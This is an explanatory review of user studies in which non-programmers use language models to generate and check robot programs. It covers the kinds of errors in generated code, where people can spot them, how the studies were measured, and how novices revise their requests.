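# User studies of non-programmers writing and checking robot programs generated by language models

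## What happens when a non-programmer programs a robot through a language model?

In end-user robot programming, people who are not professional programmers or roboticists write the instructions for a task they want a robot to do. Before language models, engineers had already built tools for this, such as drag-and-drop blocks, flowcharts and ways to teach a robot by moving its arm by hand. Since 2023, many researchers have used a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which generates text and code) to write the robot's instructions from the end user's description of the task in ordinary language. The end user then has to judge whether a program they could not have written is right, and decide whether to let the robot run it.

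A novice is a participant with little or no programming or robot experience, whatever their job. A domain worker is someone who does the job the robot is meant to help with, such as a pharmacist or a laboratory scientist. Domain workers are usually novices too, but many novices, such as a student who asks a robot arm to tidy a table, are not domain workers because they have no trade knowledge to apply to the task.

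### Why robots need reprogramming on site

Collaborative robots, or cobots, are arms with safety mechanisms that let them share a bench with people. They suit work that changes, so they need reprogramming more often than a robot that welds the same seam for five years. According to *Exploring the Adoption of Collaborative Robots for the Preparation of Galenic Formulations* (2025), small-batch production can mean reprogramming a cobot several times a week, or even several times a day. The paper looks at pharmacies that mix medicines for individual patients, where the mixing, the grid that holds the capsules and the final container can all change with the order. *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the premise that nobody can program a robot in advance for every situation. *Situated Live Programming for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that small and medium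 firms would adopt robots more readily if shop-floor workers could switch them from one process to another.

The traditional tool for programming a robot is the teach pendant, a handheld control panel connected to the robot. Schroder, Hwang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SHRIMP* that non-experts struggle with it because they have to specify joint positions and build the plan from scratch, one step at a time. Polyscope, an interface from the manufacturer Universal Robots, lets people guide the arm by hand and assemble the program on a screen, but Ajaykumar and Huang (2020) still found many difficulties with it in *User Needs and Design Opportunities*. Writing code by hand is harder still because it requires knowing a programming language and understanding reach, speed and coordinates. Karli, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Alchemist* that changing a laboratory protocol currently requires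 a robotics expert to reconfigure the robot.

### From request to running robot

Alchemist, the system that Karli and colleagues built for this problem, is a convenient one to follow through the whole process. The work starts before the end user types anything, when the system sends the language model a long opening prompt. It contains:

- the model's role (a robot programming helper), and facts about the robot such as its name, how many ways it can move and what sits at the end of its arm;
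- the function library, a fixed set of robot actions with the inputs and outputs of each;
- the objects on the bench and their sizes, in this case beakers and graduated cylinders;
- one worked example, a request together with the code that answers it.

There are rules too, including one against using functions that the model merely supposes to exist.

The function library matters most for what follows because it limits what anyone can get the robot to do. The language model only strings together calls from the library, and conventional robot software turns each call into motion. The library in *Cocobo* (Ge, Dai and colleagues, 2024) serves a wheeled service robot and has five commands: start on a wake word, go to a place, say something, ask something, and check whether a person is in front of the robot. A user can't get that robot to pour a drink, however clearly they phrase the request.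 *SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026) also starts with five functions but lets the library grow. Its software looks for sequences of calls that recur in accepted programs and packs them into new functions.

Functions also differ in how much they do. Alchemist's `pour(target_name)` does one job, pouring whatever the gripper is holding into the named container, and is easy to read. Its `move(x,y,z,roll,pitch,yaw)` sends the gripper to a position and angle given as six numbers. This function can do almost anything, but a reader has to picture where the numbers put the gripper.

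With the opening prompt in place, the end user types or speaks a request. Before passing it to the model, Alchemist adds a reminder to every request to use the function library and to return the arm to its home position at the end. If the request contains the word "pour", Alchemist also adds an instruction to put the container back on the table and release it. Some of what looks like good judgement by the model therefore comes from a developer who anticipated the task.

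After the model returns a program, some systems use software to check it before the end user sees it. Schroder and colleagues' software checks whether the gripper will be close enough to grasp each object, whether the two arms will collide, and whether an arm will hit something on the way. It corrects the plan where it finds a problem. Woods and Seifi have a second language model compare the program with the request, and allow up to five rounds of revision.

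The end user then reviews the program by reading it, watching a simulation of it, or both, and can correct it by writing another request or editing it directly. Kim and colleagues add critics, which are automatic checks that scan the execution trace (the record of the robot's positions over time) and flag problems such as a collision or excessive speed. A "Fix" button sends the critic's message to the language model, which writes a new version of the program. When the end user is satisfied, they run the program on the physical robot, if the experiment has one.

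### What the end user gets to look at

Bimbatti, Fogli and Gargioni (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Support End-User Development of Robot Programs?*, argued that most end users could not understand or check executable code. They had ChatGPT write a structured description of the task, which their software displays as blocks that the user can drag. For example, a request to pick up ten flasks, rotate each one twice and put them in a container becomes a few nested repeat and action blocks. Gargioni (2025) also uses blocks to let users inspect and correct generated code, and adds a digital twin (a simulated copy of the robot) so they can try the program before running it on the real robot.

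Alchemist generates Python, a general-purpose programming language, but keeps the code editor closed by default and puts only the model's explanation in the chat. An end user who never opens the editor therefore approves a description of the program without seeing the code. Ge and colleagues first show a list of the system's interpretations of the request, and after the end user confirms it, they show code, a written explanation and a flowchart. Schroder and colleagues show a list of steps that can be expanded into smaller movements, such as five for "pour".

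Direct editing also differs between systems. In Cocobo, the end user rewrites the text in a flowchart box, and the language model then generates new code from the changed chart, which can introduce new errors. In PRAISE, the pharmacists' system from *Preparation of Personalized Medicines through Collaborative Robots* (Gargioni, Fogli and Baroni, 2025), the end user picks another container from a drop-down list, and ordinary software writes the choice into the program without using the language model again.

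In *Robo-Blocks* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the program is "generated" only in a loose sense, because the end user assembles the blocks. The model helps the user invent a story for a small social robot, breaks the story into goals and offers hints about which blocks to use.

### A small example

Suppose a scientist types "pour the 100 ml cylinder into the beaker". With a library like Alchemist's, and with names simplified for reading, the model might return this:

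```
pick("cylinder_100ml")
pour("beaker_500ml")
place("cylinder_100ml", "start_position")
open_gripper()
go_home()
```

The arm picks up the cylinder, tips it into the beaker, puts it back, lets go and moves away. Suppose the bench also has a second beaker, and the second line reads `pour("beaker_250ml")`.

The program still runs because every function and both beakers exist. The arm moves as smoothly as before, but the liquid ends up in the wrong beaker. This is an execution error, a fault in a program that runs but makes the robot do the wrong thing. If the model had left out a bracket, the program would have stopped with an error message, and the fault would have been an interpretation error.

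It is debatable whether the model made a mistake here, because the scientist wrote "the beaker" and there were two. Software that checks for valid function names would not flag the line. The best argument for having the end user check the program is that the scientist knows which beaker they meant, and so can say for certain that the line is wrong.

The fault is easier to see in some forms of the program than in others. In Python it is one number inside quotation marks, in a block it is the selected item in a list, and in a flowchart it is a word or two in a box. With the low-level `move` function, the same mistake might be 0.42 instead of 0.52, which few people would spot by reading.

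### Four things to measure

Researchers could score the wrong-beaker program in four ways and get different answers.

They could check whether the robot did the task. Schroder and colleagues split each task into three subtasks and gave a point for each. In their snack task, the robot had to pour one cup into a bowl, move that cup out of the way and pour in a second. Under a rule like that, a robot that used the wrong beaker would fail.

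Kim and colleagues scored the safety of every program with five critics, covering joint speed, use of space, the angle of the gripper as it moves, collisions, and places where the arm could pinch a hand. Each critic gives 0 for an error, 1 for a warning and 2 for no issue, so a program scores from 0 to 10. A program that uses the wrong beaker could still score 10, because none of the critics checks whether the robot uses the right object.

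It is harder to measure whether the person found the fault, because researchers have to know which faults were there. The cleanest method is to use seeded errors, which experimenters put in on purpose, and count how many of them participants catch. Researchers can instead go back through recordings, as Karli and colleagues did to count errors and time debugging, but then they can count only faults that somebody eventually noticed.

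Finally, they could ask how the person felt about it. Two questionnaires turn up again and again here.

The System Usability Scale (SUS) has ten statements about a system, half favourable and half unfavourable, which people rate from 1 to 5. Each rating is converted to between 0 and 4 points, with the unfavourable statements reversed, and the total is multiplied by 2.5 to give a score from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage. The average is usually about 68, which *RoboBlockly Studio* (2026), a paper on a block-programming system for students, uses as its benchmark. In a small sample, one person can shift the mean considerably. In a group of five, someone who scores 50 points below the others lowers it by 10.

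NASA-TLX measures how demanding a task felt. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, and a lower score means a lighter load. On the performance item, a low number means the person thought they did well. The original procedure weights the six ratings by how much each mattered to the respondent, but a plain average is common, and *RoboBlockly Studio* reports one. Scores are hard to interpret without their range, because some versions run to about 20 and others to 100.

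Neither questionnaire is a good measure of how well people check programs. A scientist who never notices the wrong beaker does no work to correct it, and may well rate the system as usable and the workload as light.

### Comparing versions, and comparing people

A score also has to be compared with something. In a between-groups comparison, each group uses a different version of the software. Kim and colleagues gave nine people the critics and nine people the same interface without them. This design prevents experience with one version from affecting performance on the other, but with only nine people per group, a couple of unusually careful people in one group can produce a difference that looks like an effect of the software.

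In a within-person comparison, everyone uses every version, so each person's results with one version can be compared with their own results with the others. The drawback is that people improve with practice. Participants in the study by Schroder and colleagues did the same task three times with three versions, and anyone is likely to be better at it by the third. Researchers usually address this by counterbalancing, or varying the order so that no version always comes last. Woods and Seifi did the same with two versions.

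Ge and colleagues, Gargioni and colleagues, and Sato and colleagues each tested a single version of a system. Their studies can show what people did and where they got stuck, but not whether another design would have served them better. Karli and colleagues also tested one version, but compared life scientists with roboticists. These groups differed in more than programming skill, because the life scientists also knew the laboratory task.

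The studies also had different entry conditions. Sato and colleagues and Woods and Seifi admitted only people with beginner-level programming experience or less, while Gargioni and colleagues looked for people who work in the pharmaceutical field. Kim and colleagues set conditions on age, language and country, but not on programming experience. The language models span several generations, from gpt-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.1. Any difference between two rows of the table below could come from the people, the model, the robot or the form of the program.

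| Year | Study | Participants | Robot | Language model | Form of program shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Karli and colleagues (Alchemist) | 5 life scientists, 5 roboticists | System supports UR5, Panda and TIAGo | GPT-4 | Explanation in chat; Python in an optional editor |
| 2024 | Ge and colleagues (Cocobo) | 16 people with limited programming experience | Temi service robot | GPT-4 | Editable flowchart, with code and explanation |
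| 2025 | Gargioni and colleagues (PRAISE) | 9 people in the pharmaceutical field | Cobot; remote test with simulated robot actions | gpt-3.5-turbo (GPT-4-turbo in the 2025 design paper) | Blocks, after a chat |
| 2026 | Kim and colleagues (RoboCritics) | 18 people from a university mailing list | UR3e arm | gpt-4o | Code in chat, plus simulation |
| 2026 | Sato and colleagues (Robo-Blocks) | 14 novices | Misty II social robot | gpt-4o | Blocks that the participant assembles |
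| 2026 | Schroder and colleagues (SHRIMP) | 35 people | Two Franka Panda arms | GPT-5.1 | Expandable list of steps, plus simulation |
| 2026 | Woods and Seifi (SkillComposer) | 12 novices | Simulated care robot | Separate coder, evaluator and documentation models | Summary of function calls, with explanation |

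## Which errors do generated robot programs contain, and where can a person see them?

*Forgetful Large Language Models* (Chen and Huang, 2023) classifies the errors in 30 programs that language models wrote for one laboratory task. It distinguishes interpretation errors, such as a missing bracket, from execution errors, such as using the wrong beaker.

They found four types of interpretation error:

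- a name error, where the program uses a function or variable that nothing has defined;
- a syntax error, such as an unclosed bracket;
- an import error, where the program lacks the line that loads a library it needs;
- a ROS error, where the program doesn't connect properly to the Robot Operating System, the software that passes messages between the parts of the robot.

Execution errors were either factual or physical. In a factual error, the model made up a number, such as the height of the beaker, although the prompt contained the real one. In a physical error, a step made no physical sense. For example, one program had the robot pour out the cylinder, move it back over the beaker, lower it and open the gripper.

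The division is less clear in practice. Python reports an undefined name only when it runs the line that uses it, so a name error late in a program can stop the arm halfway through the task with a full cylinder in its gripper.

### The "forgetful" models of 2023

In Chen and Huang's task, a UR5 robot arm had to pick up a 25 ml graduated cylinder, pour its contents into a 500 ml beaker and put the cylinder back. They gave ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), Google's Bard and the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2 the same prompt ten times each. None of the 30 programs completed the task. Only 5 had an interpretation error, but all 30 had a factual error, a physical error or both.

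Chen and Huang called the models "forgetful" because so many of these errors contradicted something in the prompt. The word describes the models' output, since the experiment can't show what happened inside them. Adding an instruction to treat everything in the prompt as fact did not help.

Two other changes helped. Chen and Huang added a function that looks up an object's dimensions, so the model no longer had to copy the numbers. In the request, they also reminded the model to call the pour function without first moving above the beaker, and to put the cylinder back on the table before opening the gripper. The table shows the results before and after both changes.

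| Model | Programs that completed the task, out of 10 | Factual and physical errors | Programs with an interpretation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0, then 6 | 19, then 1 | 4, then 4 |
| Bard | 0, then 8 | 20, then 1 | 0, then 2 |
| LLaMA-2 | 0, then 4 | 18, then 3 | 1, then 6 |

(Chen and Huang's text gives Bard a 70% completion rate, but their trial-by-trial results show eight successes.)

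All 12 programs that still failed had an interpretation error, which the computer would have reported. The number of programs with such an error rose from 5 to 12, perhaps by chance or because the extra function gave the models another name to get wrong.

The results with the reminder are weaker evidence than they appear, because it warned the models about mistakes they had just made on the same task. A novice who hasn't yet seen the robot drop a cylinder wouldn't know to write such a reminder. Alchemist avoids this problem by automatically including an instruction about pouring that a developer wrote in advance. The models are now several generations old, so the completion rates are out of date, but the two categories are still useful.

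### Invented actions, skipped steps and wrong heights

One common fault in generated robot programs is using something the robot does not have. *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models* (2026) lists programs that used a variable called `ball_position` without defining it, or gave the function `sawyer_pick()` a setting it does not accept.

The problem is worse in industrial robot languages, which have few public examples for a model to learn from. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, had a model write five programs in RAPID, the language of the robot manufacturer ABB. All five looked complete, but only one passed a check of its content. The faults included `DIRead` and `DInput`, which sound like sensor-reading instructions but aren't valid RAPID. When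 the researchers supplied extracts from ABB's manual and from 106 working examples, all 21 new programs had a valid structure. A review of ten programs from the full system still flagged four, for faults including missing tools, unsafe motion and excessive speed.

A program can also use only real functions and still skip a step. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, asked a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to stack a red cube on a green one. With the names simplified, its program was:

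```
target = position("green_cube") + 5 cm upward
go_to(target)
open_gripper()
```

The arm never picks up the red cube. On a real robot, this model completed the task in 3 of 25 attempts. A program written by experts completed it in 21 of 25, so a failed run does not prove that the program was wrong.

Generated programs can also contain extra or misplaced steps. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) gives the example of a tea-making plan that pours the tea twice and never adds any tea. *Towards No-Code Programming of Cobots* (Kranti, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2024) found that, in simulated assembly tasks, models wrote accurate step-by-step instructions but had problems with loops and reusable functions.

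Wrong positions are harder to spot. Zhou and colleagues' robot moved boxes with a suction cup and released each one at a height 40 mm above a reference point. That height was right for a box 100 mm tall, but the program reused it for a 200 mm box, which needed 140 mm. The release point was then 60 mm below the top of the box, and the simulated suction cup failed to let go, even though every instruction was valid and the arm could reach every target.

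The wording of the request also affects how often a program works. In *RoboInspector*, Ying, Du and colleagues (2025) ran each combination of task, model and instruction 50 times in simulation. With GPT-4o, a robot told only to throw the rubbish succeeded 64% of the time. The rate was 82% when the instruction mentioned the bin, and 86% when it also specified the space the robot could work in. An end user may well leave out the bin because it seems obvious.

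### One request, several programs

A language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random, so the same request can produce different programs. Some models let users reduce this randomness by lowering a "temperature" setting. According to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), even the lowest temperature does not guarantee identical output, because of how graphics processors run calculations in parallel. The same paper reports that GPT-5 does not let users change the setting. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), which deals with ordinary C++ software, describes programs whose structure changed between attempts.

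A small difference in a robot program can determine whether the task succeeds. Schroder and colleagues saw prompts fail even though they closely resembled earlier successful ones. The new plan put the steps in a different order, which left the arm where it could not reach its target. Participants found this frustrating.

Fares and Herbold (2025), in *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, measured the variation on real factory code. They worked with AKE Technologies, a company that builds production and testing systems, and asked Llama 3.1 70B to modify existing RAPID routines. The model ran on local hardware because the code was confidential. There were three tasks:

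- change one argument, such as the speed, in every instruction of a routine;
- add an instruction that moves the arm to a point offset from an existing position;
- reverse a routine so that the arm travels back the way it came.

The researchers used 1,720 test routines, each a simple movement between two positions that the arm only passes through. The model produced ten outputs for each input, and a custom validator checked every output against rules the researchers had written with AKE's developers. For the first task, it checked that the requested argument had changed everywhere and that nothing else had changed. For offsets, it checked that the output used the right position and the correct one of two offset functions. It also detected missing or extra instructions, names that broke the company's conventions, and the wrong type of movement.

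Fares and Herbold report "accuracy" of 99%, 92% and 84% on the three tasks with English prompts, but they counted an input as a success if at least one of its ten outputs was correct. The share of inputs for which all ten outputs were correct was much lower.

| Task | All ten outputs right | At least one right | None right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change an argument | 74.1% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Add an offset | 39.9% | 92.0% | 8.0% |
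| Reverse a routine | 52.9% | 83.7% | 16.3% |

A company with a validator can keep generating programs until one passes, but someone without a validator gets a single program and has to judge it. For the offset task, these figures imply that a single output is correct between 45% and 87% of the time. The share of reversal inputs with ten correct outputs fell to 27.7% when the prompts were in German.

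The published breakdown of mistakes covers only the inputs for which all ten outputs failed. When changing an argument, the model sometimes altered other arguments, often the speed, to match a long position name. When adding an offset, it changed the original instructions or inserted unnecessary ones. Most reversal failures involved the robot's home position, where AKE's rules require an intermediate movement on the way out but not on the way back. A newcomer who didn't know this rule could hardly catch the mistake. The validator checks only the text of a routine, and the test did not include running these routines on a robot or in simulation.

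### Error rates in 2026

Newer models do better, but success rates depend heavily on the task and the function library. Fu and colleagues tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, with 100 trials per task in each condition. The newest were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025. Programs by human experts succeeded 88.5% of the time, and no model matched that in one attempt with low-level functions. The comparison slightly favors the experts, who could run and debug their programs first. Models did better when the library contained more ready-made functions. They matched or beat the experts on four of the seven tasks when used in a system that let them run the code, read a description of what had changed and try again, and that also gave them some other aids.

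Automatic checks also make a large difference. In *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, by then an old model, 15 household tasks on a real robot. Unchecked programs succeeded on 6. Sending Python's error messages back to the model for correction raised that to 7. The researchers' own system, which combined a simpler programming language with checks on the code and the robot's surroundings, succeeded on 14. They counted a program as successful if it ran without errors or failures such as collisions, so one that fetched the wrong bottle would apparently have counted.

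Other 2026 results vary just as widely. *Semi-Automated Programming of Industrial Robotic Systems Using Large Language Models* (Syniawa, Droste and Kuhlenkötter, 2026) reports success rates of up to 95% for simulated electrical cabinet assembly with a high-level function library. In *Auto-HSI* (2026), DeepSeek v4 and Gemma 4 models wrote programs for groups of robots. When the prompts were not highly detailed, the robots did what the researchers wanted in 68.75% of trials in the hardest category, forming shapes.

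*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study, examined GPT-6 Astra as it controlled robots directly, sending numerical commands one action at a time instead of writing a program. Choosing the wrong object, category or order accounted for only 0.2% of failed actions. Failures to grasp or align objects and unwanted collisions were much more common.

The 0.2% figure suggests that current models rarely mix up objects while carrying out their own plans, and that most of the remaining problems are physical. It doesn't show that the wrong-beaker problem has gone away, because Du and colleagues compared each action with the intention that the model had stated for it. If the model states that it will pour into the 250 ml beaker and then does so, the action counts as correct, even if the scientist meant the other beaker.

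### Where each fault becomes visible

The table below shows where a person might notice each fault. The column for flowcharts and blocks is inferred from what such displays usually contain, because none of the work described above tested whether people find these faults there.

| Fault | Reading the code | Flowchart or blocks | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax mistake or missing import | Yes, for a programmer | Usually hidden | Program stops with an error message | Program stops with an error message |
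| Action the robot lacks | Only by checking the function library | Perhaps, if no matching block exists | Program stops, perhaps partway | Program stops, perhaps partway |
| Missing, extra or misordered step | Yes, if the function names are clear | Yes, probably the easiest place | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong object | Yes, for someone who knows which was meant | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if the scene shows both objects | Yes |
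| Wrong position or height | Rarely, since it is only a number | Rarely, since blocks often hide the number | Yes, if the dimensions are right | Yes |
| Target out of reach, or awkward joint position | No | No | Yes | Yes, when the arm stops |
| Collision | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, if the scene includes the obstacle | Yes, but perhaps only on contact |
| Excessive speed | Sometimes, if the speed appears as a number | Only if the block shows the speed | Yes, with a measurement; hard to judge by eye | Yes, once the arm is moving |
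| Different program from the same request | Only by comparing two outputs | Only by comparing two outputs | Only if the motion differs | Only if the motion differs |

Domain workers are best placed to catch a wrong object or a missing step because they know the task. But a pharmacist or a professional programmer could read the whole program carefully and still miss the physical faults.

### Why careful reading misses collisions and speed

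A robot program mostly lists positions for the gripper to reach. Other software works out how the arm gets there, so the program doesn't show the space that the elbow and forearm move through. The code usually leaves out obstacles as well. In an example from Nie and colleagues, the command `forward 3` needs three metres of free space, but the robot has less than two metres in front of it.

The path can also depend on very small details. In RAPID, `MoveL` moves the gripper in a straight line, while `MoveJ` lets it follow a curve that suits the joints. A one-letter change can therefore send the arm through a different part of the room. Here is part of an instruction from the AKE study:

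```
MoveJ pR7_400, vR7_rapid, z50, toR7_active
```

The reader sees that the speed is `vR7_rapid`, but its value is defined elsewhere. The `z50` lets the arm start turning towards the next target about 50 mm early, so the gripper may never pass through the position named in the line.

Even a speed written as a plain number may describe only the gripper. Imagine a simple arm with two links, each 40 cm long, whose gripper moves straight outwards at 10 cm per second. If the links have length $L$, the gripper has speed $v$ and the elbow is bent by an angle $b$ from straight, the elbow has to turn at

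$$\frac{v}{L\sin(b/2)}$$

When the elbow is bent at 90 degrees, it has to turn at about 20 degrees per second. When the arm is almost straight, with 10 degrees of bend, the elbow has to turn at about 164 degrees per second, eight times as fast. The code doesn't show this difference, because the line and the gripper speed are the same in both cases. It also doesn't show that a real controller may slow the arm down or stop it with an error.

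Joint positions can also change during a run. Zhou and colleagues' system stacked 14 boxes in a simulated factory cell, but on one attempt the controller stopped after six boxes because a wrist joint had gone out of range. This resulted from the combination of the target, the shape of the arm and the way the joints had moved during earlier cycles. Sending the arm through a different resting position between boxes fixed the problem.

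Someone has to look at the robot's motion to find faults like these, so Kim and colleagues apply their critics to the execution trace. A simulation provides such a trace before the real arm moves, but it includes only the obstacles someone has put in the scene. In a home, furniture moves and the robot's map may have gaps. Nie and colleagues therefore check each stretch of the program against the latest map just before the robot carries it out. If a destination lies in an unmapped area, the robot first drives to the nearest point known to be reachable and looks again.

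## How do newcomers write and revise robot programs with a language model?

Novices tend to start by asking for the whole task at once. If that fails, they ask for smaller pieces until the robot does what they want or they decide the result is good enough. That decision matters because in some of these studies a program counted as finished when the participant said it was.

### Revising a program by chat and flowchart

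Ge and colleagues used social media to recruit the 16 people, aged 16 to 30, who tested Cocobo. Participants saw a sample program and a tutorial video. They then practiced under supervision, making the Temi robot drive somewhere and back, and making it greet people and offer directions. After that they had three tasks, with 25 minutes for each:

- an after-hours office patrol that visits four places with little backtracking and reminds anyone still there to leave;
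- a tour of an exhibition area, with an introduction at each stop and a proper ending;
- a visitor guide, where staff enter a visitor's name and destination in advance and the robot later leads that person to the right room.

The visitor guide is the hardest of these because the program has to store information and handle unregistered visitors. Besides the chat and the editable flowchart, participants had MagicDebug, a tool that let them select boxes in the flowchart and discuss only those. They could run the program on the robot whenever they liked.

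All 16 participants completed the three tasks, 10 of them within the time limit and the rest after it, as the rules allowed. The mean System Usability Scale (SUS) score was 72.3, slightly above the usual average. Fifteen participants found the chat natural, and five said that clearer and more logical requests gave better results.

Twelve of the 16 participants found the flowchart intuitive, but three found it hard to use without basic programming knowledge, and one could not tell what an update had changed. The overall response is still encouraging, because novices may not look at code at all, as Karli and colleagues saw with Alchemist.

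Only one participant made that last complaint, but it probably matters more than that suggests. Cocobo regenerates the program after each request in the chat, so a request to reword the greeting could also alter the route. Someone who can't see what changed has to check the whole program again. MagicDebug could have helped, because it directs a change at the selected boxes, but only four people used it, and the rest didn't find it especially useful.

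Many participants also had trouble with the language model itself. It sometimes returned output in the wrong format, or wrote so much that people thought the system had crashed. Some kept rewording a request and still didn't get what they wanted. One participant was pleased that the model added interactive details they hadn't thought of, but such additions are welcome only if the person notices and agrees with them.

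Ge and colleagues did not report whether the finished programs were correct. They encouraged participants to refine each program until satisfied with it and then signal to the researcher, so a patrol that missed one of its four places would apparently have counted as complete if the participant hadn't noticed.

### Learning to ask for one step at a time

Woods and Seifi measured how people's requests changed with experience. Their 12 novices programmed the simulated care robot with SkillComposer and with a baseline version, which lacked the growing function library and the second model that checks programs. Both versions looked the same on screen.

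Participants practiced by having the robot move a banana 25 cm to the right. They then used each version to have the robot rearrange objects on a table, prepare a meal and feed the person in its care. They could send as many prompts as they wanted.

| Task | Baseline: people who succeeded, prompts, time | SkillComposer: people who succeeded, prompts, time |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrange objects | 6 of 12, 5.8 prompts, 6:09 | 11 of 12, 1.9 prompts, 3:20 |
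| Prepare a meal | 11 of 12, 8.2 prompts, 6:10 | 11 of 12, 3.2 prompts, 3:59 |
| Feed the person | 9 of 12, 6.6 prompts, 3:48 | 8 of 12, 3.5 prompts, 4:16 |

(Prompts and times are averages, with times in minutes and seconds.)

People tended to begin with requests that covered several objects, such as swapping the knife and the spoon. To swap them, the robot has to put one somewhere else first, and the baseline often failed at such requests. Participants gradually learned to ask for one object or action at a time. One described splitting a single task into six or seven prompts. Another said of the baseline, "I have to kind of program a little bit." That seems right, because deciding what to move first and where to put it in the meantime is programming, even when the instructions are in English.

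Woods and Seifi also ran the baseline on fixed requests with nobody there to help. It succeeded 2% of the time on requests such as feeding someone a peach and then a banana, while 9 of the 12 novices completed the feeding task with it. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the requests were different and the novices could try again. But much of the gap probably comes from the novices splitting up the task and correcting the robot as they watched.

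SkillComposer did more of this work itself. It succeeded on all the multi-step feeding requests in the unattended test, and in the user study it needed fewer prompts for every task. It had no advantage in feeding, where people often had to make small corrections at the end. Checking made the system roughly four to five times slower to produce a program, which is annoying for small corrections such as moving the spoon two centimetres.

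Eleven of the 12 participants preferred SkillComposer. Its mean SUS score was 72.1, against 61.4 for the baseline, but the difference was not statistically significant with so few participants. Schroder and colleagues also found that people settled into three different prompting strategies.

Prompting a robot one step at a time is closer to operating it by remote control than to programming it, because the robot acts after each prompt. A novice who prepares a meal with eight prompts does not necessarily end up with a program that would prepare another one tomorrow. If the plate starts in a different place, some of those steps may no longer work.

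### When the model gives hints instead of a program

Sato and colleagues had participants do the programming themselves. The 14 participants spent 1.5 to 2.5 hours with Robo-Blocks and the Misty robot. They watched an introductory lecture and a demonstration, then sketched a storyboard on paper. They had 20 minutes to develop the story with the language model, and another 20 to turn it into goals, build the program from blocks and run it on the robot. One or two researchers explained the interface when necessary but did not guide design decisions.

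If someone wants Misty to be a study companion, the goals might include greeting the user and asking how studying is going. The optional hints might suggest speech, face or arm blocks and how to set them.

Eleven of the 14 opened at least one hint while programming, and the average was about five per person. Sato and colleagues sorted the participants into three patterns:

- two were dependent, and relied on the hints to build their programs;
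- four were independent, of whom three never opened a hint and one read some but changed nothing;
- eight were collaborative, and combined the hints with work of their own.

Participants often changed patterns between phases of the same session. Six of the eight who wrote the story independently became collaborative when they had to program, while two others accepted help with the story and then programmed alone. A designer who classified users by their first few minutes would have been wrong about most of them.

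Four participants could not program one of their tasks because a hint from the model described something the robot couldn't do. One wanted the robot, Misty, to go off every hour, and the model suggested a timer block that didn't exist. The model made these mistakes even though its prompt described the robot's capabilities and every available block. The participants also had a description of the robot's abilities on screen.

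An invented function in a generated program eventually causes an error message, but one in a hint doesn't, so the beginner keeps looking through the menus, unable to tell whether the block doesn't exist or they just haven't found it yet. The blocks did at least keep the invented function out of the finished program.

Participants could also form false expectations without the model's suggestions. One had expected a modern robot to understand its surroundings, but Robo-Blocks did not use Misty's sensors, so every program was a fixed script. The participant thought the interface should make this limitation clear.

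The mean SUS score was 73.85 across 13 participants, with one other response lost. Participants rated the system higher for ease of learning than for usefulness. Sato and colleagues analyzed the finished programs to see how people used the hints, but did not report a score for whether the programs worked as intended.

### What happens without a language model

Software could fill in missing steps in robot programs before language models were used to do it. In *Understanding On-the-Fly End-User Robot Programming*, Stegner, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had 21 people use Tabula, a tablet tool that combines speech with drawing. A user might say "put the groceries in the kitchen" and draw a line on a floor plan from the garage to the kitchen. A program synthesizer, software that searches for a sequence of actions to satisfy the request, then adds the step of picking up the groceries and chooses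 a kitchen cabinet for them.

The user therefore gets a program containing decisions they didn't make, as they would from a language model. Eleven participants commented positively on the automatic assumptions and 13 commented negatively; four did both. Some found the additions sensible, while others felt they were losing control or doubted that the robot could know where the groceries belonged.

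Only one of the seven participants who knew no programming languages appreciated the assumptions. Seven people are too few to settle much, but the result counts against the idea that beginners want software to fill in the gaps more than other people do.

Participants using Tabula had neither a robot nor a simulation to watch, so they relied heavily on a list of the program's steps. Six wanted to redo or change their program after reading it. Eleven would have preferred to alternate speech and drawing, one step at a time, but Tabula required the whole spoken command first. Novices using Woods and Seifi's baseline also moved toward working step by step, although the software didn't require it, because it worked better that way.

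Tabula took some learning. The tutorial videos lasted 26 minutes, with pauses for practice and questions, and 11 of the 21 participants still described a gap between understanding the rules and applying them. One of them had to remember which words the robot would understand, which a language model ought to make easier. The mean SUS score was 69.9. Twelve participants had some programming experience, so they were not all novices. Stegner and colleagues did not score the programs for correctness.

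In 2025, Ayalew, Wang and colleagues, in *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, did score them. Their online study had 409 participants, far more than any of the language-model studies. Each person used one of four programming methods, chosen at random, to complete three household tasks with a simulated robot. All four used blocks:

- in sequential programming, the user puts actions in order and adds loops and conditions;
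- in trigger-action programming, the user writes rules, such as leaving the room if a person enters it;
- in goal-only programming, the user states the desired result, and the software works out the actions through reinforcement learning (a process that finds the behavior that earns the most reward);
- in full specification, the user also lists the actions and conditions the software should consider.

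The researchers ran every program in simulation. If a task had random elements, such as a toy that could start in any room, they ran the program five times from different starting points and counted it as correct only if it worked every time. The faults in the last column come from the paper's *Supplementary Material*, and the percentages there refer to participants who submitted a wrong program.

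| Method | Correct programs | Confidence, out of 5 | SUS | Most common fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 72% | 4.12 | 67.9 | Not allowing for different situations (48%) |
| Trigger-action | 68% | 4.31 | 68.9 | Not allowing for different situations (45%) |
| Goal-only | 60% | 4.05 | 61.6 | Not allowing for different situations (46%) |
| Full specification | 51% | 3.63 | 54.5 | Leaving out necessary actions or conditions (49%) |

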